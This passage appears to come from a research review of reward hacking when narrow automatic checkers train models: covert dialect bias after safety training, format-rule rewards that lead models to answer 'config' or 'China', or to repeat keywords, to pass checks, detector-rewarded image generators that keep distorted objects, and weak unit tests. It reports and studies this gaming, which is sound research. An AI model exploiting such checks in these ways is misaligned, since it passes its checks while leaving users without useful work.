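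Dialect effects can be small. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) measured how strongly ten open models associated dialects with adjectives relevant to housing. Negative words such as "shady" became more likely after African American English than after standard English, but only by 0.18 standard deviations on average. This was modestly more than the differences they found when they replaced the dialect text with trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Some opposites, including "dirty" and "clean", became more likely together, so part of the effect may be general confusion about unfamiliar text rather than a consistent stereotype. They also found more negative associations with Nigerian Pidgin.

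The pattern also appears in German. *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, 2025) reports that models including GPT-5 rate speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German.

Bias can also appear in friendly language. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models wrote stereotyped accounts of African Americans' upbringings in extremely positive terms. A checker that detects only hostility would pass these accounts.

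### Whether training increases covert bias

These later results do not show whether training reduced or increased the bias, because they do not compare a model before and after it was trained against overt bias. Studies that make such comparisons mostly found little change. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained Llama 3 and Mistral on several sets of human preferences and measured covert dialect bias before and after. The two models started with very different biases, and training had relatively little effect on either, though Llama 3 changed slightly more. The experiments included longer training and preference data translated into AAE.

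*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared small models from three families before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Stereotyped preferences changed modestly, with differences by model and type of bias, and came from much the same parts of the network as before. This also looks more like bias left over from before post-training than bias shifted to where checkers don't look.

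The strongest evidence for an increase comes from *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta trained to be a safe assistant. Some of the 9,232 prompts were explicit and asked how far the model agreed that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". Others were implicit and asked the model to match the words itself. On the explicit prompts, the rate of biased answers fell from 49.6 percent in the base version to 8.1 percent in the safety-trained version. On the implicit prompts, where random matching would give 50 percent, the rate rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent.

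Both versions had the same initial training, so something in post-training caused the rise. Sun and colleagues attribute it to how the model interprets "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts. The base model represented the words about equally as races and as colours, but the assistant treated them mostly as colours, so its training against racism may never have taken effect. In a smaller Llama 3 model, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the words with one from a text that was clearly about race, and the biased share fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

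That explanation also makes the result harder to interpret. If the assistant reads "black" as a colour, matching it with "revolver" may be weak evidence of how it would treat Black people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the assistant gave the biased answer only 38.5 percent of the time, less often than chance. Post-training did increase a kind of answer that its safeguards missed, but how much of the increase was racial bias is debatable. A displacement ratio would not help, because the two rates come from different questions and the researchers chose how many of each to ask.

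Training aimed directly at covert bias can also have uneven effects. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the same ratings it had given the standard version. When the model then rated tweets one at a time, as in training, the gap between dialects shrank for about half of the 12 traits and grew for others. The paper gives conflicting lists of which traits improved. When the model rated both versions side by side, a format not used in training, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, mostly by small amounts.

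Other biases may grow while developers concentrate on race and gender. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons of base models with versions trained to follow instructions. In one comparison, the trained versions favoured female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. Both effects were much weaker in the base models. This would be displacement if the training had rewarded fair treatment by race and gender but not by disability. Testing this would require knowing what the training data covered and how the models behaved before and after training.

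## Instruction following scored by format rules

People often give a chatbot format requirements, such as "under 200 words" or "as a numbered list". A short program can check many of these requirements exactly, and developers use such programs to test and train models. The programs do not check whether the answer is correct or useful.

Models trained only on format checks usually got better at following format rules that were not in their training. But they usually got worse at the task itself, which the checks did not cover, and some answers shrank to a single word. Rewards that also depended on content mostly prevented this decline.

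### The 25 rule types of IFEval

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a test with 541 prompts. Each prompt makes a request and adds one or more rules, which belong to 25 types:

| Group | Types | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | Bullet points, a title in double angle brackets, highlighted passages, labelled sections, JSON, or one of several fixed answers |
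| Keywords | 4 | Including a word, using it a set number of times, avoiding it, or using a letter a set number of times |
| Length | 4 | A number of words, sentences or paragraphs, or a number of paragraphs with one starting with a given word |
| Letter case | 3 | All capitals, all lower case, or a set number of words in capitals |
| Added content | 2 | A postscript, or placeholders such as "[address]" |
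| Combination | 2 | Repeating the request before answering, or giving two answers |
| Start and end | 2 | A fixed closing phrase, or quotation marks around the whole answer |
| Language | 1 | A given language throughout |
| Punctuation | 1 | No commas |

Even a simple rule can lead a checker to reject a correct answer. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text comparison fails because of the formatting marks. IFEval therefore also has a loose score. It tests eight versions of the answer, one for each combination of keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes. The loose score can also accept a wrong answer, since one that is too long may pass once its first line is removed.

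### How the checks became rewards

*Tulu 3*, which gave RLVR its name, already used checks of this kind as rewards. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) developed the method further in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They appended up to six rules to each request from a public training set and had a model write 16 answers to it. Each rule an answer passed added to its reward in GRPO training. The rules came from IFEval and from IFTrain, a set of 29 more rule types written for training. One of them requires every word to be in square brackets.

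Developers still train on such checks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, uses length limits, templates and required keywords, and gives a positive reward only when an answer meets every condition.

Pyatkin and colleagues show how a useless answer can satisfy every rule. One prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut the price of a pot to maximize daily profit. It adds four rules: use the word "interview" at least five times, write at least 972 words, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six passages. The right answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan. Instead of solving the problem, a trained model kept repeating the five required words in bold. If the repetition is long enough, it satisfies all four rules and gets the same score as a correct solution that also satisfies them.

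Other rules favour very short answers. A model that must avoid commas or repeated words is less likely to break the rule if it writes less. Similarly, the radiology model rewarded on a narrow score learned to leave findings out of its reports.

### IFBench and an added quality signal

By 2025 many leading models scored above 80 percent on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. To test whether these models could follow unfamiliar rules, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new rule types. One rule requires two statements for every question, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on IFBench.

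Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's rules. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but some of it reflects difficulty, because they also chose the new rules to be challenging.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on the rules from IFEval and IFTrain, none of which appear in IFBench. The table also includes AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to general requests:

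| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rules only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rules and quality signal | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on rules alone raised the IFBench score by 19 points, so the skill carried over to new rules. The score rose from 7 to 48 percent on rules about individual words, but only from 45 to 53 percent on counting rules. The skill also carried over less well when the numbers in a familiar rule changed. A model trained to stay under limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse with limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the lower limits.

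The model's score on AlpacaEval, which tests answers to general requests, fell by 12 points. Its score on school mathematics barely changed, from 84.3 to 83.2, so it had kept at least some of its skills.

To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general-purpose reward model that scores the overall quality of an answer. If $V$ is the reward from the rules and $S$ the quality score, the final reward is

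$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7, \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

If passing the rules is worth 1 point, a good answer that passes gets 2, a poor answer that passes gets 0.5, and an answer that fails gets 0 however good it is. The quality signal restored most of the AlpacaEval score but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

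### Answer quality before and after training

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on answer quality in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They trained small models in five set-ups on rules from IFEval and IFTrain. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, then rated each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it dealt with the request, without seeing the rules. On average, the models followed the rules on 45 percent of IFBench prompts after training, up from 27 percent, but answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with declines in all five set-ups.

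Some loss of quality is acceptable when a model has to obey an awkward rule, but quality also fell, by 1.26 points, on prompts where a model passed both before and after training. One prompt asked for an explanation of some Python code and forbade using any word more than five times. The original model gave a short explanation, which passed and was rated 7. After training, the model answered only "config", which also passed but was rated 1.

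Quality fell further, by 2.05 points, where training turned a fail into a pass. One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The original model defined all four but left out the markers. The trained model wrote the markers and the four names but no definitions.

The trained models wrote much less, so a judge that prefers long answers could exaggerate the decline. But this judge also penalised long answers with little content. When Yoon and colleagues tried a different reward, one model's answers became more than three times as long and very repetitive, and its rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

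These results show displacement. The same shift appears on ComplexBench, a wider benchmark that scores several kinds of requirement separately:

| Model | Format and length | Usefulness and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 → 50.5 | 51.1 → 40.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 51.5 → 55.1 | 54.9 → 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 → 56.0 | 60.3 → 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 57.7 → 63.1 | 63.3 → 62.6 |
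| Tulu 3 8B | 51.4 → 55.4 | 58.9 → 50.0 |

Format scores rose by 2.6 points on average, while usefulness fell by 6.3. Models that reasoned before answering lost less usefulness. They could write four times as much text, so this fits the idea that a model reallocates limited effort, but their training also differed in other ways, such as the learning rate. Across ComplexBench and two similar benchmarks, rule-only training improved just 14 of 45 scores.

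Released models show a similar pattern. In three pairs of OLMo 3 models, the version trained with reinforcement learning followed more rules but gave worse answers than the version from the previous training stage. The reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so the format rewards may not be the only cause. Much larger models can also neglect the task. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The reply passed the format check but got a rating of 2, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the rule.

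### Limiting drift and rewarding likely answers

A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves quality mainly by keeping the model from learning. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty enough to keep Qwen3-1.7B's quality at its original level, the model followed the rules on 23.0 percent of prompts, barely more than the 22.2 percent before training.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, also found that this penalty did not solve the problem. They wrote trap prompts, never used in training, to elicit shortcuts. For example, a user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, and the model can pass the check by returning `<<title>>`. With rule-based checks alone, the rate of shortcuts on these prompts peaked at 66 percent. In their main comparison, adding a language model that judged whether each answer did what the user wanted reduced the rate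 from 14.5 to 7.6 percent.

Yoon and colleagues tried to preserve quality without a judge. For a request $x$, rules $c$ and an answer $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x).$$

The format checks are a proxy for the first term on the right, the probability that the answer satisfies the rules. They don't measure the second term, the probability of the answer given the same request without the rules. The last term doesn't depend on the answer.

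Rewarding the second term directly led to the long, repetitive answers, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, instead sets a range for this term. The original model writes one answer with the rules and one without, and their likelihoods mark the ends of the range. An answer within the range gets a small bonus if it passes any of the rules, and an answer above the range gets no reward. With CALIF, the five set-ups followed the rules on 35 percent of prompts on average. The improvement was less than half that from rule-only training, but quality stayed at 4.59, whereas rule-only training lowered it.

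### The LIFT experiment

In October 2026, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, compared IFTrain with LIFT-Train, their own training set. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on each set and tested it after 180 steps:

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
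| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

Each training set helped most on the benchmark that resembled it. Neither set was designed to match AdvancedIF or ComplexBench, where scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points after training on IFTrain and rose by 0.9 and 0.3 points after training on LIFT-Train.

In the IFTrain run, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it followed every rule and 1/256 otherwise. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum, while the median length of answers to prompts held out from training had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By then, 28.5 percent of the answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned a high reward. Goldstein and colleagues continued the run to step 390, when the median was 18 words and the share of short, highly rewarded answers was 38 percent. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's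 1911 revolution with no word repeated more than four times, the model wrote only "China" and earned the full reward.

LIFT-Train asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline. Some rules apply to only one section, such as writing it in German, and programs check these. A language model judges whether the section also meets requirements about what it must discuss. A document with the right format and no real content therefore earns little. With this reward, the median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no highly rewarded answer had fewer than 30 words.

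In a sample labelled by people, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 passages that did not meet the requirement and rejected 6 of the 227 that did. Even a lenient check on content may be enough to stop a model from answering with one word.

Different prompts could also explain why only one run collapsed. LIFT-Train asks for documents on encyclopedia topics, which require long answers, while many of IFTrain's requests do not. Goldstein and colleagues therefore trained on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, in which the rules applied to the whole answer, as in IFTrain. Answers did not collapse there either, but this version still asked for documents on the same topics, so it does not fully separate the effects of the reward and the prompts.

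The CALIF experiment makes that separation better because its two rewards used the same prompts and training settings, and only the rule-based one lowered quality. Both groups were presenting an alternative to rule-only training, so they had a reason to make it look bad. Pyatkin and colleagues had no such reason, and the decline they reported was caused by their own method.

The LIFT results also show that the damage was limited. Scores on the wider benchmarks fell only slightly, and without margins of error, the drop of 0.8 points could be chance. After IFTrain, the model improved by 2.8 points on LIFT-Bench, where a nearly empty answer scores close to zero, so it probably still wrote full documents when a prompt asked for one. However, an overall score can change little while its components change more, as the separate ComplexBench scores for format and usefulness show.

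### VerIF and mixed rewards

Training on a mixture of format and content checks can improve a model on both. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used programs to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to check style and content. The reward was the average of the two results. They trained an early version of Tulu 3 on 22,000 instructions, each with about six requirements.

The model's IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5, with gains in most categories of rule, including ones that the training had not covered. It also got better at following instructions in other languages and in multi-turn conversations, although the training data contained only single requests in English. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues had seen that score fall when they trained with rules alone. However, their model started at 33.5 and so had more room to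 fall, which makes the contrast less clear. A second model that Peng and colleagues trained fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

The carry-over to new format rules agrees with the IFBench results, so it doesn't contradict the LIFT experiment. The two differ in what happened to content, and Peng and colleagues tested the role of the judge by removing parts of the reward. CFBench, in the last column, covers a wide range of requirements, including content:

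| Checks in the reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 63 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 59 |
| Language model only | 81.7 | 70 |
| Both | 84.5 | 72 |

When trained with programs as the only checkers, the model improved on the format rules in IFEval but got slightly worse on CFBench, a wider benchmark. Programs could check only about 22 percent of the requirements in the training data, so this version had less to learn from. That may explain its smaller gain on IFEval, but not its drop on CFBench.

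*RECAST* (2025) reports a more favourable result for training only on requirements that programs can check. The resulting model did better than a baseline on requirements that need a language model to judge, though not as well as a model trained on both kinds. However, the baseline was trained on a different dataset, so the improvement over it may come from better training data rather than from the rules.

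## Image generators rewarded by an object detector

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear", into a picture. Developers can train such a model with an object detector, a program that finds and names the objects in an image. The model receives a reward when the detector finds what the prompt describes.

This kind of training made one open model far better at drawing the right objects in the right places. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, automatic measures of image quality fell sharply. The penalty prevented most of that loss, but the model's pictures for any given prompt still became more alike.

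### How GenEval scores a picture

The usual checker is GenEval, which Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) introduced in *GENEVAL*. Its 553 prompts come from templates filled with the same 80 COCO object types that CHAIR uses for captions:

| Skill | Prompts | Example | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a bench | The object is present |
| Two objects | 99 | a cow and a horse | Both objects are present |
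| Counting | 80 | four giraffes | The number of objects |
| Colours | 94 | a purple bear | The object's colour |
| Position | 100 | a dog right of a tie | Where one object is relative to the other |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a red umbrella and a blue couch | The colour of each object |

The detector draws a box around each object it finds. GenEval counts the boxes and compares their centres to work out positions. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose the best-fitting colour name. A picture passes only if it matches every part of the prompt.

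Ghosh and colleagues compared these verdicts with human judgments of 1,200 images. GenEval's verdicts matched the human judgments 83 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88 percent of the time.

GenEval doesn't check the background, the lighting or whether the picture looks real, so it misses errors such as distorted shapes, empty backgrounds and damaged textures. A tennis racket with a bent frame passes if the detector still recognises it as a racket. Ghosh and colleagues point out that GenEval can count the people in a picture but not the fingers on their hands.

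### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GenEval's detector to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. The generator turns random noise into a picture step by step. The starting noise normally determines the result, so Liu and colleagues added fresh noise at each step to give GRPO varied pictures to compare, 24 for each prompt. The training prompts followed GenEval's templates but excluded its test prompts.

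The reward gives partial credit. If a prompt asks for $N$ objects and the detector finds $n$, the reward for counting is $1-|n-N|/N$, so an image in which it finds three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. When a prompt specifies colours or positions, the model gets part of the reward for drawing the right number of objects and the rest for getting the colour or position right.

The penalty for drifting, known as the KL penalty, has a simple form here. At each step, the model computes an average next picture $\mu_\theta$ and adds noise with a fixed variance $s^2$. If the original model would have computed $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, the penalty for that step is proportional to

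$$\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2s^2}.$$

The reward depends only on what the detector finds, but this distance depends on the whole picture, including the background.

To look for damage, Liu and colleagues measured quality on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. DeQA is a model that scores distortions and damaged textures, and the aesthetic score predicts how attractive a picture is. The other three measures predict human preferences, which also depend on how well a picture fits its prompt:

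| Version | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Trained with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Trained without penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |

Both trained versions reached a GenEval score of 0.95. Without the penalty, all five quality measures fell, including DeQA by 1.30. With it, DeQA fell by only 0.06 and the three preference scores rose. The penalty slowed training, but it did more than stop training early, since the model trained with it still reached the same GenEval score.

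Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they rewarded the model for drawing legible text. DeQA fell to 3.66 without the penalty and stayed at 4.06 with it. When they used PickScore as the reward, quality held up even without the penalty, probably because PickScore overlaps with the quality measures. But the model lost variety, which PickScore does not reward. The pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results.

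Some of the improvement carried over to new objects. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues trained on only 60 of the 80 object types, and the score on the other 20 rose from 0.64 to 0.90. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, the shape score of the model trained on all 80 types rose from 0.567 to 0.613, while its texture score fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, report a less favourable result for Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev, another open generator. In the version with the highest GenEval score, 0.89, UnifiedReward's rating for matching the prompt rose from 3.30 to 3.45, but its ratings fell from 3.62 to 3.51 for coherence and from 3.24 to 3.09 for style. Wang and colleagues proposed a rival method, which lost less quality than Flow-GRPO when both scored 0.85 on GenEval.

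They also asked people to compare pictures from models trained to draw text. People chose the original model's picture as the best in quality 33 percent of the time, and the picture from the Flow-GRPO version with the highest text score 8 percent of the time. Their choices are evidence that training on a narrow reward can damage pictures, though the reward here came from a text reader rather than an object detector.

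### What the training taught, skill by skill

A GenEval score of 0.95 could mean that the model had learned to draw new things, or only that it had become more reliable at drawing things it already could. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, tested this on the released Flow-GRPO models. They generated 32 pictures for each GenEval prompt before and after training. They required the exact number of objects, whereas GenEval's official rule often accepts extra ones. Under this stricter rule, training raised the score from 0.51 to 0.91.

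They then calculated how many tries the original model would need to match a single picture from the trained one. If $m$ of $n$ pictures are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The original model needed 4 to 10 tries on prompts that tested single objects, two objects, counting and colours. It could already draw a correct picture for almost all of these prompts, and training mainly made it succeed more often.

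On position prompts, by contrast, training on the detector taught the model to arrange objects in ways it had rarely or never managed before. The share of correct pictures rose from 16 to 94 percent. Even with 128 tries per prompt, the original model would have solved only 89 percent of these prompts. It failed 31 of them in all of its first 32 tries, and the trained model got those right 93 percent of the time. For "a dog right of a tie", the original model usually drew a dog wearing a tie, while the trained one drew a dog and a tie side by side.

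For the other five skills, a developer could get 90 percent of the gain from training by using the same detector to choose among eight pictures from the original model. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't drift, but it takes eight times as much computation per picture.

Zhang and Liu also compared the versions trained with and without the penalty. Their average scores were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.92, but individual prompts changed a great deal. The table gives the number of correct pictures out of 32:

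| Prompt | Original | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |

The original model drew the purple bear as a toy, which the detector labels "teddy bear", a separate type. The model kept drawing toys with the penalty, but without it drew an animal and passed every time. So the penalty also prevented some score improvements, though a person might well accept a purple toy as a purple bear.

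Without the penalty, every picture took on the same pale background, and different starting noise led to nearly the same composition. The detector could not measure either change. The success rate also fell more than 10 percentage points below the original model's on ten prompts, compared with one prompt when the penalty was on.

Even with the penalty, variety declined. Zhang and Liu found that the average visual distance between eight pictures generated from the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. The distance between correct pictures also fell, from 0.34 to 0.24, so the decline wasn't only because there were fewer failed pictures, which vary a lot. GenEval scores each picture separately, so it can't penalise similarity between pictures.

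### Distorted objects that a detector accepts

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the damage more directly in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, an open image generator, with several different rewards. One reward came from Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for any named object. It covers many more kinds of object than GenEval's detector, but it too does little to check whether an object is well formed.

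As the detector's score rose during training, DeQA and the scores for beauty and human preference fell. The pictures became simpler, with the objects in the centre. Models trained with the various rewards drew warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether the rewards penalised such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean and a flawed picture for the same prompt. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs and scored the clean one higher in 46 of the other 59. It did not favour flaws, but it usually failed to penalise them, which shows that recognising many kinds of objects doesn't make a detector sensitive to their shapes. HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences, never gave a tie, but it scored the flawed picture higher in 94 pairs.

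However, the study's own benchmark results make the damage less clear. WISE uses GPT-4o to judge pictures, including how realistic they are. The second benchmark in the table combines clarity, authenticity and beauty in a perception score, and EvalAlign measures how faithfully a picture represents its subject. ArtifactReward is an extra reward that Hong and colleagues built to penalise visible flaws:

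| Model | Measure | Original | Detector reward | Detector and ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | WISE realism | 0.355 | 0.410 | 0.555 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | Perception | 0.406 | 0.423 | 0.434 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | EvalAlign faithfulness | 0.764 | 0.783 | 0.895 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | WISE realism | 0.547 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Perception | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.451 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | EvalAlign faithfulness | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.984 |

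Training on the detector alone improved five of the six scores; the larger model's realism on WISE fell. The smaller model started with much less realistic pictures, so learning to draw recognisable objects may have helped it more. The measures that fell during training also put more weight on colour and visual appeal, which can decline while objects become easier to recognise.

Hong and colleagues did not count flawed pictures before and after training, but they tracked the ArtifactReward score, which is higher for cleaner pictures, and report that no existing reward raised it meaningfully. This is evidence that training on the detector failed to remove distortions, which is closer to residue (errors that were already there) than to displacement (errors that training shifted there). Adding ArtifactReward improved all six scores in the table, so the model could draw cleaner objects when the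 reward covered distortions.

### Correct pictures that an ageing detector rejects

GenEval also has false alarms, and they have become more important as generators have improved. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments of pictures from eight models and compared them with GenEval's verdicts. The table gives the percentage judged correct for six of the models, without rewriting the prompts:

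| Model | GenEval | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's scores were slightly too high for the oldest model and far too low for the newest. It ranked Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people judged Gemini the most accurate of the three. When Kamath and colleagues added detail to the prompts before generation, as many newer systems do, people accepted 96.7 percent of Gemini's pictures. GenEval therefore has little room left to measure progress, although its scores suggest that it has more.

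One cause is that GenEval checks positions by comparing the objects' bounding boxes. If a suitcase is under a table, the boxes overlap so much that GenEval will probably reject a correct picture. Unusual viewpoints cause similar mistakes, and newer generators produce pictures unlike those on which Ghosh and colleagues validated the method. Some apparent errors in the pictures are therefore mistakes by the checker, as with CHAIR's miscounts in captions.

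These false alarms may account for part of Flow-GRPO's gain. Kamath and colleagues did not test the Medium version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they found that GenEval scored the Large version 7.4 points too low. If the gap was similar for Medium, around 7 of the 32 points that Flow-GRPO added could have come from making correct pictures easier for the detector to recognize. The trained model tends to draw objects well apart on a plain background, which would have that effect. A reward that rejects a suitcase properly placed under a table also discourages natural arrangements.

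The same can happen with text. Wang and colleagues show a picture whose words are correct but so slanted that the text-recognition system gave it only half the full score.

GenEval 2 is a harder replacement. It has 800 prompts, and half of its 40 object types are outside COCO. Each prompt has between 3 and 10 elements, such as an object, a colour or a relation. In place of a detector, a model that can answer questions about images gets one question per element. If $p_i$ is the probability it gives to the right answer for element $i$, the score for the picture is

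$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N},$$

so one missing element pulls the whole score down. By human judgment, the best of the eight models got every element right for only 35.8 percent of prompts. But the questions are only about what the prompt mentions, so GenEval 2 doesn't cover distorted limbs or a missing background either.

Letting a second checker overrule the first can also limit false alarms. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that turns each prompt into a fixed list of requirements and checks them mostly with detectors and similar tools. It edits or redraws the picture until every requirement passes or it reaches its limit of 32 generations and edits. The system doesn't pass a picture if any requirement fails or the tools can't confirm it.

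If the same requirements repeatedly block a picture, a model that reads both images and text audits those requirements and can accept the picture anyway. It can override the standard checks on attributes, scenes and some relations, but not on counts or positions such as left and right. The full EPIC system, of which the audit is one part, raised the GenEval 2 score of an unchanged generator from 34.2 to 71.5 percent.

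### Displaced errors or avoidable drift

Flow-GRPO's loss of quality without the penalty fits this report's definition of displacement, because optimizing against the detector caused it. But a better GenEval score did not require this loss. If the model had been forced to divide a limited capacity between correct objects and clean pictures, the version with the penalty should also have lost quality when it reached the same score, yet it lost very little.

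A formula that Wang and colleagues use explains why a penalty can do this. For a prompt $c$, training with a penalty of weight $\beta$ would ideally end with the model producing picture $x$ with probability

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $r$ the reward. Two pictures with equal rewards keep their original odds. Suppose that, among pictures with full reward, the original model draws three clean ones for every flawed one. The ideal trained model keeps that ratio of three to one. Without the penalty, a model that drew only flawed pictures with full reward would do equally well, so nothing in the objective prevents the ratio from drifting. The 143 ties in the UCLA study suggest that clean and flawed pictures often do earn the same reward.

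The formula implies that pictures with full reward should stay as varied as they were, but in actual training, Zhang and Liu found that correct pictures became more alike even with the penalty. Liu and colleagues also report that reward hacking still occurred on some prompts. So most of the lost quality looks like drift that a penalty can limit, while the loss of variety is more likely to be displacement that persists despite it.

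The penalty worked much better here than for format rules, where Yoon and colleagues could preserve answer quality only by preventing most of the learning. One possible reason is that the original image generator could already draw a correct picture within 32 tries for 92 percent of GenEval's prompts, so it seldom had to change much to earn the reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also learned to draw positions it had almost never drawn correctly before.

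Like GREEN in radiology, DeQA and the preference scores don't count errors, so they can't give a displacement ratio. They are also automatic checkers with limited coverage.

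## Small code models trained on weak unit tests

Unit tests miss any bug that their inputs don't trigger, even though they look like a more reliable reward than an object detector because they check a program by running it.

In July 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reported a preregistered experiment, with its main questions and analyses fixed before data collection. Small models trained on tasks with either about three tests each or about a hundred. Models trained on the weak tests earned extra reward for wrong programs, but wrote correct programs almost as often as the others. The errors that passed the tests were mostly ones the models already made, and the number of truly wrong programs that passed probably changed little, so the result is close to residue. However, the training was short, and in other experiments systematic gaps in a checker ruined a model.

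### How a wrong program passes its tests

Suppose a task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text, and a model writes this:

```python
def longest_run(text):
    best = run = 0
    for c in text:
        if c.isupper():
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 0
    return best
```

The program compares a run with the longest one so far only when it reaches a character that isn't a capital. If the text ends with capitals, it never counts the last run. These three tests miss the mistake:

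```python
assert longest_run("ABcd") == 2
assert longest_run("aBCDe") == 3
assert longest_run("abc") == 0
```

A fourth test with "aBC" would catch it, because the program returns 0 instead of 2.

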